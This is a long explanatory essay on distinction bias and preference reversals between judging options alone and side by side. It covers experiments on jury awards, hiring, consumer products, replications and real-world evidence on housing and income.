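Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory, in which a person who judges one thing calls to mind others of its kind and judges it against them, extends this to problems that have nothing obvious in common. In one experiment, people considered multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, among the elderly, and fishing with cyanide in Asian coral reefs. Those who saw both problems thought the disease more important, but cyanide fishing ranked higher when each person saw only one. Hsee and colleagues' explanation is that myeloma seems minor among human diseases, while cyanide fishing seems serious among ecological problems. People who see only one problem have no reason to compare diseases with damage to reefs.

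A choice can also bring in new motives. When people chose between better air in Denver and a video recorder for their own television, they overwhelmingly picked the air, yet most would pay more for the recorder when they considered the two separately. Hsee and colleagues concede that people choosing directly may have felt selfish about putting a small comfort of their own ahead of a whole city. If so, the comparison affected their motives as well as making the value of clean air easier to judge.

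Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, applied the idea to law. In American civil trials, a jury normally decides one case, and lawyers may not mention what other juries awarded. Sunstein and colleagues expected jurors to judge a fraud against other frauds and an injury against other injuries, just as people call an eagle large and a cabin small while knowing the cabin is bigger. Such relative words do no harm, but jurors award money, and a dollar is supposed to mean the same in every case.

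To find out whether it does, they recruited 1,035 people in Travis County, Texas, who were eligible for jury service. Each person read about a large company that had done wrong and judged how severely to punish it. Each then read about a company that had done a different kind of wrong, said whether it deserved more, less or the same punishment, and judged how severely to punish it too. Every pair of cases included one physical injury and one financial loss. In one pair, a child went to hospital after a childproof safety cap failed, and a company sold repainted cars as new. The plaintiff had already received $500,000 in compensation in every case, so the only question was punishment. About two-thirds of the people answered in dollars and the rest on a scale.

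The median punitive award, averaged over the three injury cases, was $1 million when people judged the injury by itself and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. The same people also judged threats to human health and to the environment, and the health causes also did better when compared.

The comparison case always came second, which could have raised awards by itself, but then the financial awards should have risen too. A more serious worry is that people had to say which company deserved more punishment just before they named a sum. That question encouraged them to distinguish between the companies, and jurors who merely knew about another case might have distinguished less.

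Sunstein and colleagues ask whether judgments that each seem sensible alone still make sense together, and they treat inconsistency as an injustice. They believe that most people would trust the judgments they make with more cases in view, but they did not test this. They also raise strong objections to their own ideal of coherence. People may have no consistent ranking of wrongs underneath their varying answers, and different groups may rank the categories differently. Even a ranking that everyone accepted might be a poor basis for law, because ordinary people punish out of outrage and hardly consider whether a penalty will deter others. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is not sufficient for a good outcome, and consistently biased judges would also be coherent. They settle for correcting the worst anomalies.

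Comparison also leaves one source of inconsistency mostly untouched. Sunstein and colleagues found that the awards in an earlier study roughly fitted a simple formula:

punishment in dollars = outrageousness of the behaviour × severity of the harm × translation factor.

People of different ages, incomes and ethnic groups largely agree, on average, about how outrageous an act is, at least among cases of the same kind. But they have little idea how many dollars a given amount of outrage should cost, so each person or jury chooses a dollar scale more or less arbitrarily. Mock juries deliberating on the same case sometimes reached awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more. A juror who sees a second case can put the two awards in a sensible order, but she still doesn't know whether they should be in the thousands or the millions.

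Sunstein and colleagues would rather give more power to judges, who have seen many kinds of case, and perhaps set up commissions to check penalties across whole areas of law. They do not propose showing jurors other cases, partly because whoever chose the cases could push the award up or down.

### Hiring one person or comparing two

A job candidate's sex is another category people can use when they are unsure what a figure means. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, tested whether comparing candidates makes employers rely less on sex. Unlike the jury study, their experiment included a later measurement of each candidate's performance.

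They had 180 American college students do a task twice. Some added up sets of five two-digit numbers, which people tend to think men are better at, and others searched for words in a grid of letters, which people tend to think suits women. Then 554 students played employers. Each employer learned a candidate's sex and first-round score, the average score, which was 10, and a few details that all candidates shared, such as being a student. She could accept the candidate or take someone at random from the pool, and she earned a dollar for every correct answer her employee gave in the second round. Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored 10 or 9. Others saw a man and a woman together, one with 10 and the other with 9.

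Each extra correct answer in the first round predicted 0.85 more in the second round for the maths task and 0.71 more for the word search, while the candidate's sex made no reliable difference. An employer who wanted to earn as much as possible should therefore have chosen candidates by their first-round scores.

In the maths task, employers chose as follows.

| Candidate | Employers who saw this candidate alone | Employers who saw both candidates |
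|---|---|---|
| Man with a score of 9 | 65% accepted him | 3% chose him |
| Woman with a score of 10 | 44% accepted her | 57% chose her |

Across both tasks, employers who saw only one candidate accepted 66 percent of those whose sex the stereotype favours. Among employers who compared two candidates, 32 percent chose the one the stereotype favours, 31 percent chose the other, and the rest went back to the pool. About 51 percent of employers picked the weaker candidate without a comparison, and 8 percent did with one.

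Employers who saw one candidate had two options and those who compared had three, so pure chance would give 50 percent in the first group and 33 percent in the second. The 51 percent acceptance rate for below-average candidates is therefore about what chance would produce. These employers knew the average, but knowing that neutral point was apparently not enough to make them act on a score of 9, just below it, at least in maths. In the word search, employers took the score into account whether or not they could compare candidates.

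The evidence that comparison makes employers attend to scores is stronger than the evidence that it frees them from stereotypes. When Bohnet and colleagues put both effects into one statistical model, only the effect on the use of scores remained significant. Every pair contained a man and a woman with different scores, so the experiment can't show how employers would choose between a man and a woman who were equally good. Mistakes also cost employers little, since a maths employee who had scored 9 could be expected to earn them about 85 cents less than one who had scored 10. Bohnet and colleagues deliberately used close calls because they expected stereotypes to matter most there.

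They offer two explanations. People may think more intuitively when they see one candidate and reason more when they see two. Or the second candidate may be useful evidence. Suppose an employer believes that men score *h* problems above the pool average in maths and women *h* below it, but isn't certain how large *h* is. She sees a woman with the average score, *μ*, and a man with a lower score, *b*. Both results count against her belief. In their model, she will now expect the woman to do better than a random draw from the pool if

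*h* < (*τ*² / *σ*²)(*μ* − *b*),

where *τ*² measures how unsure she is about *h*, and *σ*² how much scores vary from person to person. If she sees only the woman, she never gets that far. An average score from one woman can weaken her belief that women do worse than average, but can't reverse it.

The condition is hard to meet. The two scores differed by one problem, and first-round maths scores had a standard deviation of about 3. An employer who thinks men are half a problem above average would meet the condition only if she were so unsure that her belief had a standard deviation of more than two problems. Few people hold a stereotype that loosely, so the extra evidence probably explains only part of the change. It seems more likely that seeing a 10 beside a 9 gives employers an obvious reason to choose the higher scorer.

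Better information also corrected the bias without a comparison. In a smaller experiment, employers saw one candidate with an average score and were told the candidate's second-round score, which would determine the employers' pay. In maths, 35 percent accepted the man and 41 percent the woman, and in the word search the figures were 55 and 56 percent. So the employers had been using sex to guess the second-round score, rather than acting on a dislike of women doing maths, and they stopped once they knew the score. Similarly, the hint about distortion ratings corrected the judgments of people who saw a single CD player.

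### Merit, consistency and feeling

In these experiments, comparison corrected mistakes about merit or consistency. The better employee gives more correct answers, the better dinnerware set has more unbroken pieces, and a consistent juror doesn't punish a fraud more heavily than an injury she thinks is worse. Nobody asked the employers, buyers or jurors how they felt afterwards. Hsee and Zhang's experiments concern a different mistake, mispredicting feelings. A person can be right that one option is better and still exaggerate how much better off she will feel with it. Hsee and Zhang accept this, and their advice exempts choices such as admitting the most able students.

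Choosing the smaller serving of ice cream can look mistaken by one standard and sensible by the other. Comparison reveals that one cup holds an ounce more, and a buyer who wants the most ice cream for her money should take it. But an ounce is a difference of degree, which Hsee and Zhang would expect the eater hardly to notice, while she can see whether her cup is heaped or part empty. She may well enjoy the 7 ounces more. If so, the students who offered more for the smaller serving were forecasting their pleasure correctly. Nobody in the experiment ate any ice cream, so this remains untested.

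In one part of the jury study, some people predicted how much satisfaction they would get from giving money to a cause. Ratings for the health causes rose when people compared them with environmental ones. Sunstein and colleagues think the comparison removed a distortion, since people who judge one cause alone overlook how much more human health matters to them. By Hsee and Zhang's reasoning, someone who has given to a single cause won't have the other in mind, so she may be no more satisfied than she would have predicted without comparing. Deciding between these views would require asking donors how satisfied they were after giving.

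Comparison also helped people see differences of degree, such as the number of dictionary entries, ounces of ice cream or unbroken pieces. Hsee and Zhang think comparison exaggerates such differences, but whether a chooser gives them too much weight depends on what they are for. The employer's extra dollar, for example, arrives whether or not she notices it.

Some differences of degree also go unnoticed in use until they determine whether a thing works at all. The owner of a dictionary with 10,000 entries usually doesn't miss another 10,000 until she looks up a term that isn't there. Similarly, an extra metre on a flood barrier makes no difference to the daily lives of the people behind it until the water rises above the lower level. If someone had asked them in an ordinary year how happy they were with the barrier, their answers would not have shown that the extra metre mattered.

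## The case that neither way of judging is reliable by itself

If people miss differences that matter when they judge one option alone, and exaggerate differences that don't when they compare, then neither way of judging is a safe default. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who led the jury study, draws this conclusion in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018). He rejects the view that comparison must be more reliable because it gives people more information. He repeats the argument in *Deciding Inconsistently* (2023), a chapter of his book *Decisions about Decisions*.

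Sunstein traces the errors in both separate and joint evaluation to evaluability. Features that are hard to assess alone get too little weight in separate evaluation, and may get too much in joint evaluation, where comparison makes them clear. They get too much weight when they hardly affect anyone's experience, which is Hsee and Zhang's concern, or when the contrast between two particular options distorts how good each one seems.

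The economics blog Conversable Economist, in a 2018 post with the same title as Sunstein's paper, quotes several of his examples. In one, inexperienced baseball card traders who saw only one package would pay more for ten valuable cards than for ten valuable cards plus three less valuable ones. Traders who saw both packages would pay more for the larger one. Experienced traders also reversed their preference, though less sharply. As with the broken dinnerware, a trader can throw away the extras, so the people who compared were surely right.

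In another example, it is less clear which way of judging is better. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. The candidate with the clean record got higher ratings from people who considered only one candidate, but people who considered both preferred the one who would create more jobs. A voter who sees only one figure probably can't tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot, while a voter who sees both may think about little except the fivefold difference.

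Hsee and Zhang's theory suggests that the second voter exaggerates, since the job totals differ only in degree. But each of the 4,000 extra people employed goes from having no job to having one, which is a difference in kind for that person, even if the average constituent may notice nothing. So whether the voter gives the jobs too much weight depends on whose experience counts, as well as on whether she judged the candidates side by side or separately.

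### Averaging in one mode and adding in the other

The baseball cards fit a more general pattern. In four studies, Weaver and Garcia (2018, *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*) found that people tend to average the parts of a package when they see it alone and add them up when they see it next to another. If a reader gives a candidate's best article 9 out of 10 and a lesser one 5, including the lesser article lowers the average from 9 to 7 but raises the total from 9 to 14.

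Weaver and Garcia tested law professors, who are used to judging faculty candidates. When the professors saw one candidate alone, adding articles from middle-tier journals to an article from a higher-tier journal lowered their rating. When they saw the same candidate beside another, the extra articles raised it. In a later study, each added piece of mildly favourable information lowered ratings of a package seen alone and raised ratings of the same package in a comparison, by roughly equal steps. Weaver and Garcia attribute the change to a shift in reference points.

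Neither adding nor averaging is right for every purpose. Adding is right for baseball cards, because an unwanted card does no harm. Averaging may make more sense for a law school trying to predict how good a candidate's next article will be, since a weaker article is some evidence about that. The professors seem to have switched rules depending on whether they saw the candidates together or separately, although the school's reason for hiring was the same.

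People who put packages together don't foresee that evaluators will average the items. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz found in the seven studies of *The Presenter's Paradox* that presenters include every favourable item, even though mildly favourable ones dilute the effect of the best. In one study, presenters chose to spend extra money to make a bundle of products look more expensive, but evaluators thought it looked cheaper. Presenters may be making a mistake like the one Hsee and Zhang describe, because they compare the package with and without an item while their audience sees only one version.

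### What the other options do

Distinction bias is the tendency for comparison to exaggerate the gap between two options, but comparison can also make both look better or both look worse. In *Will Products Look More Attractive When Presented Separately or Together?*, Hsee and Leclerc (1998) ran six experiments with pairs of different products of similar overall quality. Products better than people's usual standard looked more attractive when shown separately, and products worse than that standard looked more attractive when shown together.

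Their explanation is that people's reference point changes. Someone who sees one product compares it with an average or typical one, while someone who sees two relies less on that standard and compares them with each other. In Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, Hsee gives the example of a free holiday in Paris or Hawaii. Either would please most people, but when they have to choose, they notice that Paris has no Waikiki Beach and Hawaii has no Eiffel Tower.

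Comparing two options can make good ones seem worse and bad ones seem better. Suppose Paris is 3 points better than an average holiday for sightseeing and 1 point better for relaxation, and Hawaii is the reverse. Judged alone, each is 4 points above average. Judged against each other, each has a 2-point advantage and a 2-point disadvantage, so neither seems special. Now suppose one poor holiday is 3 points worse than average for sightseeing and 1 point worse for relaxation, and another is the reverse. Judged alone, each is 4 points below average, but next to the other, each has something in its favour. People who compare don't forget the average entirely, so the real effect should be smaller than in these examples.

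This matters most to someone who could turn down both options. A couple who see two damp flats together may take the one with the better view, although they would have rejected either flat if they had seen it alone. They may have picked the better flat and still have been wrong to take it. But Hsee and Leclerc measured judgments and choices, so their results don't show whether people who chose from a poor pair regretted it later.

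What people prefer when they compare options also depends on what else is on the list. Marketing researchers have long known that adding an option clearly inferior to one of two others tends to make the better one more popular, and that an option often gains when it becomes the middle of the range. Most research on reversals has used only one or two options. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) describes three studies that added a third to the usual pairs, and in the first two the extra option changed the reversal. A reversal found between two options in a laboratory may therefore not appear when people choose from a shortlist of five.

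### How a presenter can exploit each mode

In shops and elections, somebody chooses which options and facts people see. Sunstein argues that sellers can manipulate people whether they see options alone or side by side. If customers will see only one product, the seller should make its good features easy to judge and present its weak ones as figures that customers can't interpret without a comparison. The maker of the CD player with more distortion could print .01 percent on the box without much risk, because few buyers would know whether that was bad.

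Sunstein writes that when customers will compare products, the seller needs an easy comparison on a feature that "seems self-evidently important", whether or not it affects customers' lives. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about the paper, imagines a computer company that advertises a screen with 1.073 billion colours against a rival's 16.7 million. The company says less about its battery, which lasts six hours, while the rival's lasts eight. Every figure it gives is true, so a rule against false advertising would not prohibit the ad.

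Hsee and Leclerc's advice to businesses shows how a seller can influence buyers by choosing which products they see together. They recommend that luxury car dealers carry a single make and dealers in cheaper cars carry several. A company with two new digital cameras should launch them separately if both are better than average and together if both are worse. A dealer can follow this advice without hiding anything about any car. Anyone who draws up a shortlist has the same power, as does an AI system that proposes plans.

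The blogger at Marginal Revolution still prefers to have all the information and trust himself to work out what is important, though he admits this may be his own bias. He has a point, since someone who compares options can learn to discount a flashy number, while someone who sees only one can't correct for a feature whose value she doesn't understand. But the chocolate study suggests that this discounting is hard, since most choosers went wrong even after Hsee and Zhang told them that the recipients would have nothing to compare.

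### Chad's marriage

*Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* (Jian, 2025) uses philosophy to raise a worry similar to the one Sunstein draws from experiments. It criticizes comparativism, the standard view in rational choice theory that a person's choices should rest on how she ranks options against each other, provided the rankings are consistent.

Jian imagines a man called Chad who has to choose between his marriage and a new relationship. Chad cherishes the marriage when he thinks about it by itself. But whenever he compares the two, the marriage seems mundane and the new relationship delightfully quirky, so he leaves his wife. Without the marriage to compare it with, the new relationship no longer seems quirky enough and loses its appeal.

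Jian explains this with a threshold. A snob wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. He doesn't think a Jaguar qualifies when he considers it alone, but it seems to qualify beside a very cheap Kia. The Kia may also be roomy and economical enough that he would have been content with it. The comparison changes his judgment of whether the Jaguar is expensive enough, and that judgment changes back once the Kia is gone.

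Comparison makes Chad's new relationship seem good when by itself it is bad. Hsee and Zhang emphasise a different error, misjudging the size of a difference, but their own data also include an error like Chad's in the opposite direction. In the poem book study, comparison moved sales of 80 copies from the happy side of the scale to the unhappy side.

A comparativist could reply that Chad's comparison is defective and that the theory applies only to sound comparisons. Jian answers that the usual tests of consistency don't detect the defect. If Chad has a third option, losing both partners, he ranks the new relationship first, the marriage second and being alone last, which is consistent. The theory could instead require that people compare options without distortion. But most philosophers think a rational choice is one that makes sense from a person's own point of view at the time, and Chad's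 point of view includes the distortion.

Alternatively, a comparativist could accept that Chad chose well. The new relationship will still look better to him if he compares it with his old marriage. Jian finds this unsatisfying because, on a widely held view, a rational person assesses his present situation without counting what he gave up, just as he ignores money he has already spent. Chad might also prefer to undo his choice if he could, and that new comparison would show his disappointment. Jian concludes that neither defence conclusively favours comparison, but he does not claim that judging options alone is always better.

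The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that Chad doesn't foresee that his feelings will change. If he did, he could compare a marriage he would still cherish with a relationship that would disappoint him, and he would stay. His trouble comes from not knowing this as much as from comparing. The second is that his separate judgments are the sound ones. A man who considers only his marriage may be content because he has stopped noticing what it lacks, and a comparison might show him that.

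### Judging against the whole range

Sunstein thinks a third approach, which he calls global evaluation, would be much better in the right circumstances but often isn't feasible. The term most naturally means judging an option against the full range of relevant alternatives, rather than one or none, and knowing what each feature is worth. A juror would compare a fraud with the whole range of corporate wrongdoing, and a buyer would know how every CD player on the market sounded.

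Few people can do this. A juror has one case and a few days. A house hunter can't visit every house, and some of the alternatives to any choice don't exist yet. Somebody would also have to decide which alternatives were relevant, and that person would have the influence that Sunstein worries about in sellers.

Even knowing the full range of options wouldn't be enough to predict how someone will feel living with one of them. Students who knew the worst and best exam scores could tell all the scores apart, which is what an admissions officer needs. But someone who knows the full range of kitchen sizes will see a difference between every pair of kitchens, including pairs that would feel the same to a cook who knows only her own. The chooser also has to know which differences the cook will notice.

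### Whether the goal settles the matter

Sunstein holds that without global evaluation, the right approach depends on the goal of the task. He gives consumer welfare, preventing discrimination and optimal deterrence as example goals, and thinks joint evaluation is often better in law.

The advice for preventing discrimination is clear enough to follow. Comparing candidates led the employers in Bohnet and colleagues' study to use the first-round scores. A personnel department could therefore require comparison without knowing who the best candidate was, as long as it knew the scores were informative, which it could check from past hires.

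Deterrence is harder because a penalty that deters has to reflect, among other things, how likely the wrongdoer was to get away with it. Jurors don't learn this by looking at a case alone or beside another. It may be sensible to calculate a deterrent penalty instead.

Advice on when to compare options is nearly circular if the goal is the consumer's own welfare. A house hunter should compare houses if a larger kitchen will matter to her and comparing reveals this, and should avoid comparing if it won't matter and comparing exaggerates the difference. But she can't follow this advice without knowing whether the kitchen will matter, which is what she is trying to find out.

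Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues for a working presumption in favour of respecting people's choices when they are well informed and sufficiently free of bias. A reversal makes this hard to apply, because the same person would choose differently in each mode and the dispute is about which choice is biased. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, reproduces an example of a similar difficulty from Sunstein's debate with the economist Robert Sugden. An employer enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers to keep it. In a parallel world she starts with an expensive, comprehensive plan, and prefers to keep that. Her own judgment therefore gives two answers about which plan makes her better off.

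A chooser can still learn something when the two ways of judging disagree. She can judge each house by itself, write down what she thinks, and then compare them. If she prefers the same house both times, the way of judging made no difference to her choice. If her preference changes, she can look for the feature that changed it, such as the kitchen, and ask people with kitchens of each size how much they notice the size. She has to make the separate judgments first, because once she has seen the larger kitchen, she can't judge the smaller one as if she hadn't.

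## Whether the exaggeration replicates and appears in real life

Asking people with large and small kitchens how much they notice the size is worthwhile only if comparison exaggerates such differences enough to change a decision. Hsee and Zhang's evidence came from a few experiments on students. Other researchers have since repeated two of the experiments, and studies of housing and income provide less direct evidence on the rest.

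### Repeating the 2004 experiments

Anvari and colleagues reran the poem book and word list studies with 824 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The two original studies had 609 students in total.

The poem book result replicated. People who compared the scenarios exaggerated the difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 copies and between selling 160 and 240, but not between selling none and selling 80. The word list result did not replicate, because people who compared the lists did not consistently overpredict how much difference the extra words would make.

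The word list result matters more to the theory than the poem book result, because only the word list study compared people's predictions with what they felt after doing something. Nobody in the poem book study sold any poems, so it shows only that people imagine a scenario differently when they have others to compare it with. The replication therefore confirms the theory's claim about imagination but leaves in doubt its claim about experience, which is needed to show that the difference between the two groups is an error.

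A change in procedure may explain some of the failure to replicate. The students in 2004 read their words, while the online participants copied and pasted them. Pasting 25 words is more work than pasting 10, and people who do such tasks for a living may care more about the work than about the words. When comparing the two lists of positive words, they might then expect the longer one to be nicer to read but more tedious to paste, and predict little difference overall, which would leave no exaggerated prediction to find. But this doesn't explain the results for the negative lists, where the extra words and the extra pasting should both make the longer list look worse.

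The original evidence was also weaker for the negative lists. Hsee and Zhang showed that the comparing students predicted a significant difference and that the readers reported none, but this does not directly test whether the predicted difference was larger than the reported one. A rough test is possible from their figures. For the positive lists, the comparing students overpredicted the effect of the extra words by 1.12 points, about three times the standard error (the amount by which chance would typically shift the figure). For the negative lists, they overpredicted it by 0.69 points. If the readers' answers varied about as much as those in the other groups, the standard error is around 0.4, so this overprediction falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Failing to replicate it is therefore less surprising than failing to replicate the overprediction for the positive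 lists.

The atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a group that promotes open and reproducible research, lists only this one for Hsee and Zhang. The evidence for the chocolate study, in which most people chose the option that left students less happy, therefore comes from the original data and from Hsee and Zhang's own version with noises and pictures.

The older finding that the theory builds on has fared better. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data), repeated Hsee's experiment with the two programmers. Among people who saw one candidate, the salaries for the two differed by 0.47 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.30 to 0.63. Among people who saw both, the difference was 0.05, with a range from −0.12 to 0.21. Comparing the candidates closed the gap but did not reverse it. In the original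 experiment, the evidence for a reversal was also weak among people who saw both. The shift between the two ways of judging did replicate, and the ranges for the two groups do not overlap.

At least one other study, Pires's *Studying the Distinction Cognitive Bias in Information Visualization*, has tried to extend the 2004 studies. It showed people the poem book and word list outcomes as bar charts, along with gambling results and marks out of 20, and asked how happy each would make them. Participants saw either one bar or all four. Pires concludes that the bias is worth studying in charts, which is much weaker than confirming it, and finds no link between the bias and neuroticism. Participants only imagined the outcomes, even for the word lists, so the study can't test the half of the theory that failed to replicate.

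One of his changes also shows how a small change can make the theory's categories hard to apply. His lowest outcome for the poet was 5 copies sold, whereas Hsee and Zhang had used 0. Selling 5 copies could be a small success or a failure, depending on the poet's reference point, so it is no longer clear whether the difference between 5 and 80 is one of kind or of degree.

### What a rating of 7 means

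Even a perfect replication of the poem book study would leave a measurement problem. A poet who sells 240 copies might feel much happier than one who sells 80, yet both might circle a 7 because each rates their happiness relative to others in their position. The ratings could then be flat across 80, 160 and 240 copies even if the poets' feelings differed as much as the students who compared the outcomes predicted.

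*How to Show That 9 > 221* (Michael Birnbaum, 1999) shows how badly ratings can mislead when different people rate different things. One group judged how large the number 9 is and another judged 221. On average, 9 got the higher rating, though anyone who saw both numbers would put them in the right order. Birnbaum argues that people think of 9 among other small numbers, where it is large, and of 221 among three-digit numbers, where it is unremarkable. Ratings from the two groups may therefore not share a common unit.

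This is close to the norm theory explanation of why cyanide fishing ranks above a cancer when people judge each alone, except that with numbers there is a right answer. Isolated ratings can therefore be wrong about what they are supposed to measure, and a critic can say the same of isolated ratings of happiness.

The figures also give some support to the earlier worry that the students who compared scenarios only spread their answers over the scale. Four evenly spaced answers from 1 to 9 would be about 1, 3.7, 6.3 and 9, and the students who compared the poem book scenarios gave 1.66, 3.34, 6.26 and 8.54.

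In the word-list study, by contrast, students who compared the lists left a wide gap between the negative and positive lists but narrow gaps between the shorter and longer lists of each kind. People who were merely spacing their answers evenly wouldn't have done that. Unfortunately, this study failed to replicate, and even spacing could explain the results of the study that did replicate.

The single-scenario ratings may also be less flat than they look. Hsee and Zhang reported that the rise of 0.72 points between 80 and 240 copies was not statistically significant. But their comparison between no copies and 80 gives a difference of 4.96 points with a t value of 16.15, which implies a standard error of about 0.3. If answers about 240 copies varied by a similar amount, a rise of 0.72 is more than twice its standard error and probably real. It is still far smaller than the rise predicted by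 students who compared the scenarios, so the exaggeration remains, but it would suggest that people judging one scenario can tell more than good from bad.

The study that used grades instead of numbers of buyers only partly answers the scale objection. All four grades belong to one familiar range, so students who see a B all compare it with the same A and D. Sales counts have no such shared range, and Birnbaum's effect arises when different values make people think of different ranges.

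The overall results of the chocolate study are harder to attribute to differences in how people use the rating scale, because the students who were assigned the failure task rather than choosing it rated their experience below the neutral point. People may disagree about how happy a 7 is, but contented people are less likely to rate themselves as unhappy. Comparisons between groups are therefore more reliable for differences between good and bad outcomes than for differences between good and slightly better ones. The theory depends on both kinds of difference, but its distinctive claim concerns the second.

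Pires's second experiment offers a useful way to separate feelings from scale use. Participants saw three, five or seven outcomes, three of which were the same for everyone. In a group that saw five, for example, one added outcome was better than all the shared three and one was worse. The extra outcomes should push the ratings of the shared three closer together if people are spreading their answers to fill the scale, but should matter much less if people are predicting how they would feel. Another approach is to avoid scales and observe what people do, such as whether someone with the larger chocolate would give up anything to keep it.

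### Forecasts and reports that answer different questions

A forecast can also look wrong because people answer one question when they predict and a different one when they report their experience. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, raise this problem about research on affective forecasting, the study of how well people predict their own emotions. In a typical experiment, researchers ask football fans to imagine that their team has won and to predict how happy they will be in general a few days later. After the match, the researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning football. The fans report being less happy than they predicted.

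Levine and colleagues suspected that many people take the forecasting question to mean "how will you feel about the win?" because they have just been told to imagine it. If so, they predict one feeling and later report a different one.

They tested this on the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, 439 undergraduates in California, Texas and Washington, DC, filled in a questionnaire, and the analysis used the 394 who clearly preferred one candidate. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won and if John McCain won. The other half predicted how happy they would feel about each candidate's winning. One to three days after the election, half of each group reported how happy they were in general, with no mention of the result, and the other half reported how happy they felt about the result.

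Across this study and one on exam grades, people accurately predicted their feelings about the event. They overestimated only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it without reference to the event. Separate checks showed that most people had misread the general question. Clearer wording reduced the overestimate, though Levine and colleagues don't claim it removes the error entirely. People also focus too much on one event and forget everything else that will occupy them.

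A mismatch between what people predict and what they later rate can't explain the exaggeration in the chocolate study, because both the predictions and the ratings concerned the chocolate alone. The mismatch is a much more serious problem for research on how happy people are in general after they move house or get a raise, which is where one would look for the bias in real life.

### Houses, commutes and California

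Hsee and Zhang offer little evidence of their own from outside the laboratory. They tell of a man who compared two equally expensive pairs of loudspeakers in a soundproof room and bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better. At home, its looks annoyed him so much that he moved it to the basement. They also cite an econometric study by Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, which found that people with longer commutes are less happy with their lives, even though they have larger homes or higher incomes. This fits the case of the man choosing between a short walk to work and an extra 1,000 square feet, but the study doesn't show what commuters expected when they chose, so we can't tell from it whether comparison misled them.

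A better test requires comparing people's predictions before a move with their reports after it, when they haven't chosen where to live. *Location, Location, Location* (2003), by Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, did this at a university that assigns students to houses by lottery. Before learning their assignments, students predicted that they would be much happier in the desirable houses than in the undesirable ones. After living in their houses, students in both groups reported being about equally happy.

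The lottery makes this strong evidence because chance decided who lived where. In most studies of housing, cheerful people might choose different houses from gloomy ones. The students also lived for a long time with a result that mattered to them, unlike people given a chocolate in an experiment. They lived near the houses they had missed and had friends in some of them, so they could easily be reminded of the alternatives.

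The cause is less clear from the study. Dunn and colleagues found that students gave too much weight to physical features on which the houses differed, such as location, and too little to social life, which was similar everywhere. This closely resembles distinction bias, because the students focused on what differed between the options. But Hsee and Zhang list overweighting an option's unique features as a separate cause of misprediction. Their theory also doesn't fit the case neatly. A house at the far edge of campus might mean a long walk to every class, which many students would find annoying, making it a difference in kind rather than degree. Hsee and Zhang would expect that annoyance to last, yet students in distant houses reported being as happy as the rest.

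Other causes could produce the same result. The students may have got used to their houses or persuaded themselves that they liked them. As Levine and colleagues would predict, they may also have thought the forecasting question was about how they would feel about the house, and then reported their general happiness a year later. The lottery rules out differences between the people, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

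David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found something similar on a larger scale in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* Students in the Midwest and in southern California were about equally satisfied with their lives, although both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. Their explanation, which Morewedge and colleagues quote, is that the advantages of California stand out when someone in one region considers life in the other, while people rating their own lives think about more central things.

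This result can be consistent with the survey of Chinese cities, in which people with warmer rooms were happier with their room temperature wherever they lived, because the two studies asked different questions. Someone may enjoy warm weather without being more satisfied with her life as a whole. If she thinks only about weather when choosing where to live, she may predict perfectly how much she will enjoy it and still be wrong about how happy she will be.

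### An extra $10,000 a year

Hsee and Zhang did not run an experiment on the $60,000 and $70,000 salaries in their job example, but other researchers have measured how happiness varies with income. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers analysed data from a phone app that had asked tens of thousands of employed American adults at random moments how they felt. Happiness rose roughly with the logarithm of household income, so doubling a small income went with about the same increase as doubling a large one. For roughly the unhappiest fifth, happiness stopped rising at about $100,000, well above both salaries in the example.

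The increase is small. The median person in a household with an income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a scale of 100, than the median person in one with $15,000. This gives a slope of

5 / ln(250,000 / 15,000) ≈ 1.8 points for each unit of log income.

The expected difference between $60,000 and $70,000 is then

1.8 × ln(70,000 / 60,000) ≈ 0.27 points out of 100.

On Hsee and Zhang's scale from 1 to 9, this is about 0.02 points. A woman comparing the two offers who expected the larger salary to make her even half a point happier would be overestimating the difference more than twentyfold. Killingsworth and colleagues also note that a fourfold difference in income goes with about as much extra happiness as a weekend does. By that measure, the extra $10,000 goes with roughly a ninth as much extra happiness as a weekend.

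The income data are good support for Hsee and Zhang's claim that the difference between the two salaries hardly matters to a person living on one of them. Hsee and Zhang also claim that people who compare the salaries expect the difference to matter a lot. That is very plausible, since many people would put up with a good deal for $10,000, but the income data don't include predictions. A person may also take the money for reasons other than how she expects to feel, such as paying for her children's education.

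The data support the theory's conclusion more clearly than its explanation. If people could tell only whether their income was good or bad, each person's happiness should rise steeply at their reference point and hardly at all elsewhere, yet average happiness rises smoothly. Both can be true if people have different reference points. Suppose, for illustration, that crossing one's reference point adds 20 points and nothing else about income matters. Then an average rise of 0.27 points between $60,000 and $70,000 would need only about one person in 75 to have a reference point in that range. Those few would feel a large difference and everyone else none. It is equally possible that everyone feels a tiny difference, and we can't tell which is true from averages over many people.

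This distinction matters to someone choosing a job, though. If the steps are real, she should ask whether $60,000 would feel like too little, because then the money would be worth considering. If everybody feels a tiny difference, she can more or less ignore the money.

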